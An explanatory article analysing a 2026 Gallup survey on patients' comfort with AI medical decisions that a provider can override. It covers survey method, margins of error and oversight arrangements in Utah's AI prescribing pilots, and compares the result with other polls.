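# The 2026 Gallup survey on patients' comfort with AI medical decisions that a doctor can override

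## What Gallup asked and what it found

On 10 November 2026, the West Health-Gallup Center on Healthcare in America published survey results on how patients feel about artificial intelligence (AI) in their medical care. Of the patients surveyed, 56% said they were comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions, as long as their provider could change or override those decisions. Gallup uses "provider" to mean a doctor, nurse practitioner or physician assistant who treats patients.

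By then, one in four U.S. adults, over 66 million people, had used AI tools or chatbots for health information or advice, according to West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026). Clinicians were also using AI at work. In both cases, people still made the decisions. A patient who looks up a symptom can ignore the answer, and a clinician who asks a chatbot about a drug still writes the prescription. The November question concerned a further step, in which AI makes the decision and the clinician can override it.

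### The Center and its two surveys

Gallup is an American polling company. West Health is a family of nonprofit organizations funded by the philanthropists Gary and Mary West, and its policy center works on aging and healthcare affordability. The two have run surveys together since 2018. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, Raynes and Maese's report on an earlier survey, describes the Center as a joint initiative of Gallup and West Health.

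The November release drew on two separate surveys. *Means vs. White House* (Owens and Bettelheim, 2026), an issue of the Axios health care newsletter sent the same day, reports that one survey covered 5,330 adults and the other more than 1,000 primary care physicians. (It also calls the second group "providers", a term that would include nurse practitioners and physician assistants.) The second survey is the source of the contrast that made headlines, since only 36% of the clinicians believed their patients were comfortable (Yesil, 2026, *Patients Trust AI More Than Doctors Expect*). Because the surveys were separate, nobody can match patients' answers with those of their own doctors.

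Owens and Bettelheim give no interview dates, recruitment method or margin of error for either survey. The patient survey probably drew on the Gallup Panel, a standing group of adults whom Gallup recruits by random selection and questions repeatedly. Most of the Center's surveys use the Panel, according to West Health-Gallup's *Methodology*, and reach people by web or by a mix of web and mail. The earlier survey that Raynes and Maese reported also used it, with over 5,500 adults between 27 October and 22 December 2025, and the patient survey was nearly the same size and took place in November.

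Random recruitment does not produce a sample that represents the country perfectly, because many people decline to take part. In the Center's large state-by-state survey of 2025, 51% of invited Panel members took part, compared with 6% of the people Gallup invited by mail at randomly chosen addresses. Pollsters partly correct for this by weighting, which means counting the answers of underrepresented groups more and those of overrepresented groups less.

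An example with invented numbers shows how weighting works. Suppose college graduates make up 60% of a sample but 40% of the population, and 65% of graduates are comfortable with something, compared with 50% of everyone else. The unweighted result is 59%. Gallup would give each graduate a weight of two thirds (40 divided by 60) and everyone else a weight of one and a half (60 divided by 40). The result would then drop to 56%.

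Gallup's 2025 survey was online and in English, and it did not cover people without internet access. Gallup weighted the results by age, gender, education, race and Hispanic ethnicity to match census figures, but not by attitudes toward technology. If adults who answer online surveys are more at ease with computers than others of the same age and education, the weighting does not correct for that difference. This hardly matters for most questions about healthcare, but it might for a question about AI. A November survey with the same limits would, if anything, probably overstate comfort a little.

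### The question and the answers

In Owens and Bettelheim's paraphrase of the question, AI makes "diagnosis or treatment decisions" and the provider "can change or override" them. Other reporters worded it differently. Vaidya (2026), in *Patient comfort with AI’s clinical decisions tied to provider oversight*, a report for the trade publication Healthcare Dive, writes that the clinician can "review and override" the decisions. Thompson (2026), in *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*, writes that most Americans are comfortable with AI "weighing in on" their care.

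The three versions describe different arrangements. A clinician who can override an AI decision may never look at it, while one who reviews the decision does. AI that weighs in offers input but doesn't make the decision. Gallup's respondents answered one question, so at most one of the three versions describes what they agreed to. The Axios wording is the most specific and the safest to reason from.

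The "comfortable" total probably combines "somewhat comfortable" and "very comfortable" answers. When the Center asked people about discussing their own health with a chatbot, in West Health-Gallup's *Comfort sharing physical health issues with AI tools*, it offered those two options along with "somewhat uncomfortable", "very uncomfortable" and "not applicable". There was no middle option, so people with no firm view had to lean one way, and a mild lean toward comfort counts as much in the total as enthusiasm.

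Owens and Bettelheim give only the 56% total. If the November question used the same scale, that total could be 46% who were somewhat comfortable and 10% who were very comfortable, or an even split between the two, which would be quite different findings. The other 44% were not necessarily uncomfortable, since they would include anyone who answered "don't know" or "not applicable", if Gallup offered those choices.

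Comfort also implies less than trust does. Raynes and Maese found that only 4% of people who use AI for health information strongly trust its accuracy. A patient might be comfortable with an AI decision because a doctor can override it, while having little faith in the AI.

Vaidya writes that people are comfortable with AI medical decisions "but only if" a clinician can override them. The 56% figure is the share who are comfortable with an override. Supporting the word "only" would also require the share who are comfortable without one, if Gallup asked about that. Yesil writes that trust "jumps significantly" when a clinician keeps final oversight, but doesn't give the level of trust without it. Owens and Bettelheim report nothing on AI without an override.

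The 56% figure doesn't show how much the clinician's power to override adds to patients' comfort. It would add six points if 50% of the same patients would have been comfortable without it, but 36 points if only 20% would have been.

A standard way to measure the effect of the override clause is to split the sample at random, ask one half the question with the clause and the other half without it, and compare the answers. A sample of 5,330 is large enough for this. With 2,665 people in each half, the margin of error on the difference would be about plus or minus 2.7 percentage points, before adjusting for weighting.

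### Whose 56% it is

The reports differ on which group of respondents the 56% describes. Owens and Bettelheim say it covers adults who had seen a primary care provider in the past year, while Vaidya writes of "U.S. adults" and Thompson of "most Americans".

The narrower base, people who had a visit within the past year, is almost certainly the right one. Reporters often drop a qualifier to shorten a sentence, but they seldom invent one that specific. The question is also about what the patient's provider can do, which makes little sense for someone who has no provider. The narrower base also suits the comparison with clinicians, who can say little about people they don't see.

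The 56% figure covers only adults with a recent primary care visit, so the figure for all adults could differ. If three quarters of adults had a recent visit, a round number assumed for illustration, those among them who were comfortable would make up 42% of all adults. If 40% of the remaining adults were also comfortable, the figure for all adults would be 52%. It would fall below half only if fewer than 32% of the remaining adults were comfortable.

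"Most Americans" may well be true, but the 56% leaves out adults who skip primary care, so the claim requires a guess about them. These adults are more often young, healthy or uninsured. Their youth might make them more open to AI. A dislike of the medical system might make them less open to it, or might make them prefer a machine.

The base also limits claims about change over time. To show a trend, Gallup would need an earlier reading of the same question from the same kind of respondent. The 56% is a single reading, so it doesn't establish Vaidya's claim that patients are "getting more comfortable" with AI decisions. West Health-Gallup also urges caution with its own trends, because the Center surveyed by phone between February 2019 and August 2020 and later moved to web and mail, and people answer differently on the phone.

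Owens and Bettelheim do not break the 56% down by age, sex, income or use of AI. Such breakdowns would be useful but much less precise than the headline number. The Center displays a result on its data site only when it is based on at least 200 respondents. With 200 respondents, a figure of 56% has a margin of error of about seven points before weighting, and the difference between two groups of that size has a margin of about ten. A five-point difference between two small income groups, for example, could easily be due to chance.

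### How exact the number is

Those "points either way" are the margin of error. It measures sampling error, the luck of which people happened to land in the sample. For a simple random sample, in which every adult has the same chance of selection, the usual formula is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share who gave the answer and n is the number of people in the base. The 1.96 sets the level of confidence at 95%: if Gallup drew many samples in the same way and put this margin around each result, about 95% of the resulting ranges would contain the true share.

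For the patient survey, p is 0.56 and 1 − p is 0.44, and their product is 0.2464. Dividing that by 5,330 gives about 0.000046, and the square root is 0.0068. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.0133, or a margin of about ±1.3 percentage points.

The real margin is wider than this best case for two reasons. One is weighting, which counts some answers more than others and so makes the result depend more heavily on fewer people. Statisticians express this loss of precision as a design effect, the factor by which the variance grows compared with a simple random sample of the same size. The margin grows by the square root of that factor.

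The 2025 state survey shows how much a design effect can widen the margin of error. With 19,535 respondents, the simple formula gives ±0.7 points for a share near 50%. West Health and Gallup report a design effect of 3.3, which multiplies that margin by its square root, about 1.8, to give ±1.3 points. The survey was therefore about as precise as a simple random sample of 5,900 people.

Much of that loss came from Gallup's aim of getting a usable sample in every state. It interviewed 337 people in Wyoming and 441 in California, which has more than 60 times as many people, so it had to weight the Californians up heavily for the national figures. Within single states, the design effect ranged from 1.4 to 2.1. A national survey without state targets would probably have a design effect closer to that range.

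The other reason is that the 56% may describe only people with a recent primary care visit, in which case n is smaller than 5,330. The table gives the margin for three possible bases and three design effects. Of these figures, only 5,330 comes from the survey, and the smaller bases are illustrations.

| People in the base | Simple random sample | Design effect of 2 | Design effect of 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
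| 5,330 | ±1.3 | ±1.9 | ±2.4 |
| 4,000 | ±1.5 | ±2.2 | ±2.8 |
| 3,000 | ±1.8 | ±2.5 | ±3.2 |

Even the worst of these puts the lower end of the range near 53%, so sampling error is very unlikely to have made a minority of these patients look like a majority. The clinician survey is less precise because it had fewer respondents (1,000), which gives a simple margin of error of about ±3 points.

The formula for sampling error uses the share of people who gave an answer and the number interviewed, but it doesn't account for the question's wording. If Gallup had interviewed every adult in the country, the sampling error would have been zero, but people would still have been answering a question about AI that a doctor can override. If the phrase "change or override" led them to picture a doctor checking each decision, a larger sample would only have measured that impression more precisely.

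West Health-Gallup notes that question wording and practical difficulties can add error or bias to its own surveys, on top of sampling error. In the first half of 2021, it placed its regular healthcare questions inside a much longer questionnaire about COVID-19. Later analysis showed that the pandemic questions had shifted the answers to the questions that followed, even though the regular questions had not changed.

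Asking a different question can change a result by much more than the margins of error in the table. Less than five months before Gallup's release, the Pew Research Center study *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) found that only 30% of U.S. adults were comfortable with AI for tasks like diagnosis and treatment.

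## When AI decides and when it only assists

People's answers to a question about AI "making" medical decisions depend partly on what they imagine happening before a doctor gets involved. The survey question covers both a suggestion on a screen and a prescription that reached the pharmacy last week, because a doctor can override either one.

Suppose a 58-year-old woman takes 10 milligrams a day of lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug. Her home readings average 150 over 95, which is too high, and doubling the dose is one reasonable step. But too much lisinopril can cause dizziness and falls, and the drug can raise potassium in the blood to dangerous levels, especially in people with weak kidneys. An AI system at her clinic reads her record and chooses 20 milligrams.

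### From a suggestion to autonomous AI

With AI assistance, the system shows the clinician its suggestion and the reasons for it. If the clinician agrees, they write the prescription. If they are busy and never open the message, the patient stays on 10 milligrams. The AI hasn't decided anything, so there is nothing to override.

The clinic could go further and let the AI prepare the whole prescription for a clinician to approve. If nobody approves it, the patient stays on 10 milligrams, just as with assistance, even though this looks much more like an AI decision because the clinician may only have to click a button.

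Now suppose the clinic changes one setting, so that the prescription goes to the pharmacy at 5 p.m. unless a clinician stops it. The clinician might spend the same two minutes reading the same screen, but if they miss the message, the patient now gets 20 milligrams. The AI's choice takes effect by default, and the clinician can veto it. Of all the arrangements, this one probably fits the words "can change or override" most literally.

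Clinicians can also review every case afterward. The AI sends the prescription at once, and a clinician checks it within, say, a week. By then the patient may have taken seven of the stronger tablets. A week on a slightly wrong dose of a blood pressure drug usually does little harm, so a late override still prevents most of the harm. The override would be useless if the AI had prescribed a single dose of something she was allergic to.

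Reviewing every case takes time, so a clinic may check only a sample. If the AI changes 1,000 doses in a month and gets 20 wrong, clinicians who review a random 10% will see two of the errors on average. Assuming they recognize the errors they see, they have about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of finding at least one. Sampling is therefore fairly good for learning that the system makes mistakes, but it does little to protect a particular patient, since on average 18 of the 20 would keep the wrong dose.

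Autonomous AI acts without a clinician reviewing the case. A doctor could still change a dose the AI set, either at the patient's next visit or if the patient called to complain of dizziness. When clinicians review only a 10% sample of cases, the AI also acts without review for the other 90% of patients.

| Arrangement | What the AI does | If no clinician acts | When a clinician can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
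| AI assistance | Suggests 20 mg | She stays on 10 mg | The clinician makes the decision |
| Approval first | Prepares the prescription | She stays on 10 mg | Before the pharmacy receives it |
| Veto before a deadline | Sends it at the deadline | She moves to 20 mg | Before the deadline, or later for future doses |
| Review of every case afterward | Sends it at once | She moves to 20 mg | After she may have started the tablets |
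| Review of a sample | Sends it at once | She moves to 20 mg | Afterward, if her case is in the sample |
| Autonomous AI | Sends it at once | She moves to 20 mg | When she next contacts a clinician |

In every row, a clinician has the authority to change the dose. The rows differ in whether a clinician will see the case, and whether that happens before the patient takes the dose. A respondent who would accept approval first might well object to sampling, even though the provider "can" override in both.

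It also matters who the clinician is. Gallup asked about the patient's provider, so many respondents presumably pictured their own doctor. That doctor might remember that a patient fainted on a higher dose two years ago, but a physician who checks prescriptions for a technology company would know this only if it was in the record.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has put several of these arrangements into practice. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree with a company and the relevant regulator to suspend particular state rules temporarily while the company tests an AI product under supervision. State and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived the requirements and the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) signaled it did not plan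 to intervene.

The first medical pilot went to Doctronic, a company that runs a health chatbot and a telehealth service. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains the terms, which the parties signed in October 2025. A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The AI checks a national prescription database for a more recent prescription, then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illness and how well the medicine is working. If it finds the renewal appropriate, it approves another 30, 60 or 90 days. If the case is complicated or the information conflicts, it must pass the case to a physician.

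Oversight under the agreement loosens in three phases:

- For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000, physicians review every decision afterward.
- From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy later made the first step stricter. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now needs 250 filled prescriptions and the office's approval before it can move on. The office also took two drugs off the permitted list, including flecainide, a treatment for irregular heartbeat.

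Lisinopril is on that list, so the woman with high blood pressure could use the service. The AI could renew her 10 milligrams but could not raise the dose to 20, because only a clinician may change a dose. A renewal would keep her for another 90 days on a treatment that isn't working well enough, so it matters in her case even though it sounds like a smaller decision than the one in Gallup's question.

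The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) made a similar complaint in a letter of 20 April. It argued that each refill requires reassessment and a clinical decision about dose, side effects and drug interactions, and that patients who keep refilling without this may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board also objected that it had learned of the agreement only once the system was live, and it asked the state to suspend the program immediately.

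The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), two officials replied that a physician was still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care. They added that the AI had to assess whether the drug was still working and patients had to see a physician at regular intervals, in person or by video.

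The reply answers the board's worry about the first phase. It is weaker on the later phases, when the renewal goes out before any physician reviews it. The AI's assessment then depends heavily on what the patient reports, and high blood pressure usually has no symptoms. If this woman had not measured hers at home, she could truthfully have said that she felt fine.

But the human process that the AI would replace often involves little review. Doctronic points out in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. Mello, in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, adds that many prescriptions for chronic conditions change little over time, and that renewal requests by email add to prescribers' already excessive unpaid work. Asking every patient about side effects and interactions at each renewal could be an improvement on a hurried approval.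 The board described how renewals should work, but they may not usually work that way.

Early results come from the first phase only. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that over five months the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The sample was small and the physicians worked for Doctronic. Taken at face value, physicians disagreed with about nine of every 100 renewals the AI recommended. If they had reviewed the renewals afterward, those nine would have gone to the pharmacy before a physician saw them.

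Most of those disagreements may not have mattered much. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months after launch, says Doctronic's own analyses rated the disagreements reported by then between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk". The office had heard of no serious safety incidents, but it also had no robust evidence yet that the pilot was helping patients.

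The pilot's first phase more than meets the condition that Gallup's respondents accepted, since nothing happens without a physician's approval. The second phase also fits the survey's wording, although the override may come after the patient has started the pills. The third phase is harder to judge. Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists, who can see that a renewal came from an AI, can send it to one. But if nobody asks, no physician will look at 90–95% of renewals.

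A physician's name will still be on those prescriptions, which could mislead a patient into thinking a doctor reviewed the case. Under the Doctronic agreement, the state's licensing division will not enforce certain rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a company clinician whose only role in a renewal is to be its named prescriber and who has no direct contact with the patient. Patients keep their right to sue, but the waiver is hard to reconcile with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's FAQ, which says licensing standards for the responsible clinicians are "untouched".

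### Acne prescriptions in Utah

A second kind of Utah pilot comes closer to what Gallup asked about, because the AI diagnoses patients and starts new treatments. In October 2026 the state approved a service from Nolla Health that prescribes for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. Physicians review decisions afterward for the next 400 patients, then check a weekly sample. The service is already prescribing for some patients, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

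The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes the stages somewhat differently, saying that two physicians must independently approve each prescription at first. The company can apply to move to the next stage only after hundreds of cases in which physicians and the AI agreed at least 95% of the time and the AI never failed to stop when a safety rule required it. Doctronic's 91% would fall short of that. In the last stage, physicians check at least 10% of cases each month. The difference between weekly and monthly checks matters because a wrong prescription could run for several weeks before a monthly check found it.

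Utah has limited the potential harm to patients. Nolla's AI can choose only from a short list of creams and gels, and it must turn away or refer minors, pregnant or breastfeeding patients and anyone with severe acne. If a patient were seriously injured, a physician would again have to approve every prescription. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts 12 months from launch, and Nolla may not use its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm caused by the AI's output.

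For the first 100 patients, Nolla gives a physician the power to override the AI, as Gallup's question described. It arguably gives them more, because the AI's choice has no effect until a physician accepts it. That is also a reason not to treat this stage as a test of AI decisions, since in practice it works like AI assistance with a very complete draft.

After the 500th patient, it is less clear that a doctor can override the AI, because physicians review only a sample of cases. Suppose the AI mistakes rosacea, another skin condition that causes red bumps, for acne and prescribes tretinoin, which can irritate skin with rosacea. If the case isn't in the sample, a physician can correct the mistake only if the patient asks for a consultation. The patient will probably notice a problem because the tretinoin stings, and consultations are free and available at any hour.

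That is a decent argument that sampled review meets the condition, at least for acne. It is much weaker for the woman with high blood pressure, who would feel nothing if the AI left her dose too low. A person could sensibly be comfortable with sampled review for a face cream but want a doctor to approve a heart drug, and Gallup's question grouped both under "treatment decisions".

### Autonomous screening for diabetic eye disease

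Fully autonomous AI has been legal in one area of American medicine since April 2018, when the FDA authorized IDx-DR, a system now sold as LumineticsCore. It screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye that can cause blindness. People with diabetes need regular eye exams because retinopathy often has no symptoms until it has done lasting harm, but many skip the visit to a specialist.

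With this system, a staff member in a primary care office photographs both eyes with a special camera. If the pictures are good enough, the software reports whether it detects more than mild retinopathy, without needing a clinician to interpret the images first. If it does, the patient should see an eye specialist. Otherwise, the patient should repeat the test in 12 months.

The FDA has since authorized other similar systems, and since 2021 American clinics have had a separate billing code for retinal imaging that software analyzes at the point of care. Clinics use the technology mainly to reach patients during ordinary diabetes visits. It makes a narrow diagnostic decision and does not prescribe or treat, so it makes only one of the two kinds of decision in Gallup's question.

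The doctor who ordered the test can override the software's result by referring the patient to a specialist. A patient who mentions blurred vision should get that referral even after a negative test. But most primary care doctors are not trained to read retinal photographs, so they have little reason to question the result unless there is a symptom or some other warning sign.

The chance of correction also depends on whether the software misses disease or flags someone who doesn't have it. In the study of 900 patients behind the 2018 authorization, it correctly identified about 87% of those with more than mild disease and about 90% of those without it. If 1,000 people took the test and 100 of them had the disease, the software would refer about 87 of those 100, along with about 90 people who don't have it. An eye specialist would examine all 177 and correct the 90 false alarms. The other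 13 people with the disease would be told to come back in a year, and no specialist would see them in the meantime.

Eye screening arguably meets Gallup's condition because the referring doctor has the authority to override the AI and a specialist checks every positive result. But most results are negative, and these usually stand without any clinician having looked at the pictures. That objection is stronger if respondents took "can override" to mean that a doctor would be in a position to notice a mistake. Still, a test that finds 87% of cases is a large improvement for someone who would otherwise have had no eye examination that year, and a patient might accept it for that reason without caring much about the override.

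## Why other 2026 polls found most Americans uncomfortable

In the last week of June 2026, Pew Research Center asked adults how they would feel if their doctor used AI for things like diagnoses and treatments. *Appendix* (Pasquini, 2026), the set of tables accompanying Pew's report, lists 60% as uncomfortable, 30% as comfortable and 10% as not sure. The share who were comfortable was 26 points higher in Gallup's survey.

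Sampling error can't explain a gap that wide. Pew's methodology page lists a margin of ±1.8 points for the full sample of 3,488, and even a pessimistic margin for Gallup's figure is only about three points. Pew's survey doesn't look weaker than Gallup's, either. Like Gallup, Pew questions a standing panel. It recruits members by writing to randomly chosen addresses, and 86% of those it invited to this survey took part. The response rate falls to 3% if it includes everyone who declined to join the panel or later left it, so people who like answering surveys may be overrepresented. Gallup's panel has the same problem. Pew also interviewed in Spanish and reached 126 people by phone, while Gallup's 2025 survey was online and in English only.

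In Pew's survey, 36% of men and 24% of women were comfortable, as were 34% of people 65 and older but only 23% of adults under 30. The gap was widest by income, with 43% of higher-income adults comfortable and 22% of lower-income adults, according to *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026), a staff report on the news site Fingerlakes1.com. Even the higher-income group was well below Gallup's 56%.

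The wording of the two questions makes the gap more surprising. Pew asked about a doctor using AI, which sounds like AI assistance, while Gallup described AI making the decision. Anyone who would let AI decide as long as a doctor can override it should presumably be comfortable with a doctor who only consults it. If people read both questions literally, Pew should have found more comfort than Gallup.

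Pew's respondents probably didn't assume that the doctor could override the AI. The phrase "used AI for things like diagnoses and treatments" leaves open what the doctor does with the AI's answer, so respondents could easily picture a doctor reading a diagnosis off a screen and repeating it. The Fingerlakes1.com report even describes Pew's question as being about a provider who "relied on" AI. Gallup's respondents had less reason to worry about this because the question specified that the provider could change the decision.

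### What Pew found when it mentioned human review

Pew's second set of questions comes closer to Gallup's condition that a doctor can override the AI. For each of eight healthcare tasks, people could say that AI should do it alone, do it with a human making the final review, or have no part in it. Yam and colleagues report that 26% would let AI translate for a patient on its own, 52% would accept it with human review, and only 12% wanted no AI in translation.

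People were much less willing to let AI decide insurance claims. Only 5% would let it do so alone, and 46% wanted it kept out entirely. Scans and lab tests fell in between. CBS News' *Americans wary of AI in healthcare for diagnoses and insurance claims* reports that more than half were open to AI analyzing them under a professional's supervision. Fewer were open to AI diagnosing patients, and few wanted it to do so alone.

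Using AI for prescription refills was more popular than the dispute in Utah might suggest. Some 86% of upper-income adults and 59% of lower-income adults were open to AI handling refills, alone or with review.

Heath (2026), in *Patients want a human in the loop for AI healthcare tools*, writes that patients aren't comfortable with AI diagnosing conditions or judging claims "even with a human in the loop". Pew's findings would directly contradict Gallup's if most patients felt that way about diagnosis, but the 60% who were uncomfortable had answered a question that mentioned a doctor but not review. On insurance claims, where opposition was strongest, the people who wanted no AI at all were not a majority.

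### The ARISE, Ohio State and Verasight polls

Three other polls also look bad for AI at first glance, though they measured rather different things.

ARISE, a research network that studies AI in medicine, reported the lowest level of comfort. *Your doctor may already be using AI* (Handler, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes a nationally weighted survey in which only about a quarter of adults were comfortable with healthcare providers using AI and nearly a third were neutral. Most adults were therefore not comfortable, but at most a little over 40% were uncomfortable.

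Many of the same respondents had no firm view on other questions. On doctors using AI for a second opinion, 44% were neutral, and 40.3% picked the middle of the scale when asked whether AI or clinicians deserved more trust on health information. But 88.4% thought a healthcare provider would be better than a chatbot at helping them understand their care plan.

Ohio State University's Wexner Medical Center polled 1,007 adults in January 2026 and found 42% open to AI as part of their care, according to AuntMinnie's *Public comfort with AI in health care falls, Ohio State survey finds*. Openness is arguably a weaker standard than comfort, and "part of their care" could mean anything from software that takes notes to software that picks a drug.

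The polling company Verasight asked a more pointed question in May, giving 1,000 adults a list of tasks and asking for which ones they would "only trust a human healthcare provider versus an AI agent". Verasight's *Where people draw the line on AI in healthcare* (2026) reports that 62.9% chose adjusting their medicines, the highest share for any task. Just over half chose judging whether a medicine is necessary (53.3%) and interpreting lab data and records (50.9%), but only 31.8% chose giving dietary advice.

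Raising the 58-year-old woman's lisinopril from 10 to 20 milligrams would count as adjusting her medicines. But Verasight's poll compared a human with an AI agent and offered no option in which an AI picks the dose and a doctor can undo it. A person could therefore say they trust only a human in Verasight's poll and still say they are comfortable in Gallup's. If both results held for the same population, at least 18.9% of people would give both answers, since 56% and 62.9% add up to 118.9%. Those answers are consistent, because people may want a human to be responsible for the dose without minding whether a human or an AI works it out.

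| Poll | What it asked about | Override or review | Answer options | Base, sample and date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions | Provider can change or override | Probably four levels of comfort, with no middle | Adults with a recent primary care visit, from a survey of 5,330; released November 2026 | 56% comfortable |
| Pew, comfort | Own doctor using AI for things like diagnoses and treatments | Not mentioned | Included "not sure" | All adults; 3,488; June 2026 | 30% comfortable, 60% uncomfortable |
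| Pew, tasks | Eight tasks, from translation to insurance claims | Human final review, as one of the options | AI alone, AI with review, or no AI | Same survey | 78% open to AI translation; 46% want no AI in claims |
| ARISE | Healthcare providers using AI | Not in the reported wording | Included a neutral midpoint | All adults, nationally weighted; reported October 2026 | About 25% comfortable, nearly 33% neutral |
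| Ohio State | AI as part of the respondent's care | Not in the reported wording | Reported as the share "open" | All adults; 1,007; January 2026 | 42% open |
| Verasight | Tasks for which people trust only a human | Not mentioned | A list, with several choices allowed | All adults; 1,000; May 2026 | 62.9% trust only a human to adjust medicines |

### What could explain the gap

Gallup's figure is probably a little higher because its base excludes adults who skip primary care. Those adults are more likely to be young, and Pew found young adults less comfortable than older ones. But the oldest group in Pew's survey was only four points more comfortable than the public as a whole, so age alone can't have raised Gallup's figure much.

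Whatever the reason, there is also a limit to how much surveying only adults with a recent primary care visit could have raised Gallup's figure. If three quarters of adults had such a visit and none of the rest were comfortable, Gallup's figure for all adults would be 42%, still 12 points above Pew's.

Answer options could matter more, since Pew offered "not sure" as a choice and Gallup may not have. Pew counts such answers separately from skipped questions, according to its notes on the June survey (Pew Research Center, 2026). Splitting Pew's unsure 10% evenly would raise its comfortable share from 30% to 35%, and counting them all as comfortable would raise it to 40%.

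The neutral option in the ARISE survey could in principle explain nearly all of the gap with Gallup. If every neutral respondent had leaned toward comfort, the total would have been about 57%, almost exactly Gallup's result. It is more plausible that neutral respondents would have split evenly, which gives about 41%. Because the surveys also differ in wording, measuring the effect of a neutral option would require randomly assigning people in one sample to answer with or without it.

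Poll results also depend on how many respondents already use AI for their health, because those people think better of it. Handler and colleagues found that 36.6% of such users trusted AI "a lot" or "a great deal" to interpret lab or imaging results, compared with 10.4% of everyone else. At those rates, about 17% of a sample would have that much trust if a quarter of it were users, and about 23.5% if half were. Doubling the share of users would therefore raise the figure by less than seven points. This calculation applies whether using AI made people trust it or trusting it made them try it.

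If anything, the mix of people in these polls makes the lower comfort levels more surprising. In Ohio State's poll, 51% said they had used AI to make important health decisions without consulting a professional. In Verasight's, about 44% had used AI tools for their health within three months. The questions differ, so the shares aren't directly comparable, but both samples appear to include plenty of AI users. Verasight also recruited partly through online targeting, which may favor people who spend a lot of time online.

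Verasight's respondents were about twice as likely to insist on a human for adjusting medicines as for dietary advice. The same people answered the same question about both tasks in one poll, so the 31-point difference is good evidence that the task matters. But a difference in tasks doesn't explain why Gallup and Pew got different results, because both asked about diagnosis and treatment. ARISE and Ohio State asked about AI in care more broadly, which should have raised their figures by letting people think of harmless uses.

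The surveys' dates probably don't explain the difference. Pew asked its question less than five months before Gallup's release, and its results had shown little increase in comfort over the previous three and a half years.

The remaining possible explanation is the promise that a provider can override the AI. Pew's questions about tasks suggest that such a promise could make people much more accepting of AI. Human review raised openness to AI translation from 26% to 78%. For insurance claims, the results by race and ethnicity imply that slightly more than 40% of adults would accept some role for AI, compared with the 5% who would accept AI acting alone. These gains of roughly 35 to 50 points are larger than the gap between Gallup and Pew.

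They probably overstate the override's effect in Gallup's survey, though. Pew compared AI that works alone with AI whose work a human checks. Pew's comfort question already involved a doctor, so mentioning an override there would add less. Final review also means that someone will look at the case, whereas a provider who "can" override the AI may never look at it. People choosing among AI alone, AI with review and no AI may also choose review partly because it is the middle option.

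An override lets a doctor correct a wrong dose, but it doesn't address some other objections to AI. In Pew's survey, 51% expected AI to make the privacy of health information worse, and 47% expected it to harm relationships between patients and providers. An override also reassures patients only as far as they trust the doctor. A quarter of adults had little or no confidence in how doctors would handle AI in healthcare, while 34% had some confidence and 26% had a lot.

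Adding five points for people who were unsure and four for the older base raises Pew's 30% to roughly 39%. The remaining 17 points would have to come from the wording and anything else that differed between the surveys. The override clause is the most obvious explanation, but Gallup's phrase "diagnosis or treatment decisions" may also have brought different situations to mind than Pew's looser "things like diagnoses and treatments". Only a randomized experiment could separate the effects of these two wording differences.

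### Whether patients are becoming more comfortable

Gallup has measured patients' comfort only once, so its survey can't support Vaidya's claim that they are "getting more comfortable" with AI making medical decisions. Other pollsters, however, have asked the same or nearly the same question more than once.

HLTH's *60% of U.S. Adults are Uncomfortable with AI in their Healthcare* (2023) reports that Pew surveyed 11,004 adults on 12–18 December 2022, which was about two weeks after ChatGPT came out. Pew asked how they would feel if their own provider relied on AI to do things like diagnose disease and recommend treatments. According to IT-Online, 60% said they would be uncomfortable and 39% said they would be comfortable.

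| Question | Earlier result | 2026 result |
|---|---|---|
| Comfortable with own provider using AI for diagnosis and treatment (Pew) | 39% (2022) | 30% |
| Uncomfortable with it (Pew) | 60% (2022) | 60% |
| AI will lead to better health outcomes (Pew) | 38% (2022) | 37% |
| AI will lead to worse health outcomes (Pew) | 33% (2022) | 36% |
| AI will worsen the patient-provider relationship (Pew) | 57% (2022) | 47% |
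| Open to AI as part of own care (Ohio State) | 52% (2024) | 42% |
| AI can make some health processes more efficient (Ohio State) | 64% (2024) | 55% |

The nine-point drop in comfort may come mostly from the answer options. The two shares in 2022 add up to 99%, so almost no one was counted as unsure. In 2026, 10% picked "not sure". If all of them would have answered "comfortable" without that option, the 2026 figure would be 40%, practically the same as in 2022. If all of them would have answered "uncomfortable", the drop would still be nine points. So Pew's results fit either no change or a fall in comfort.

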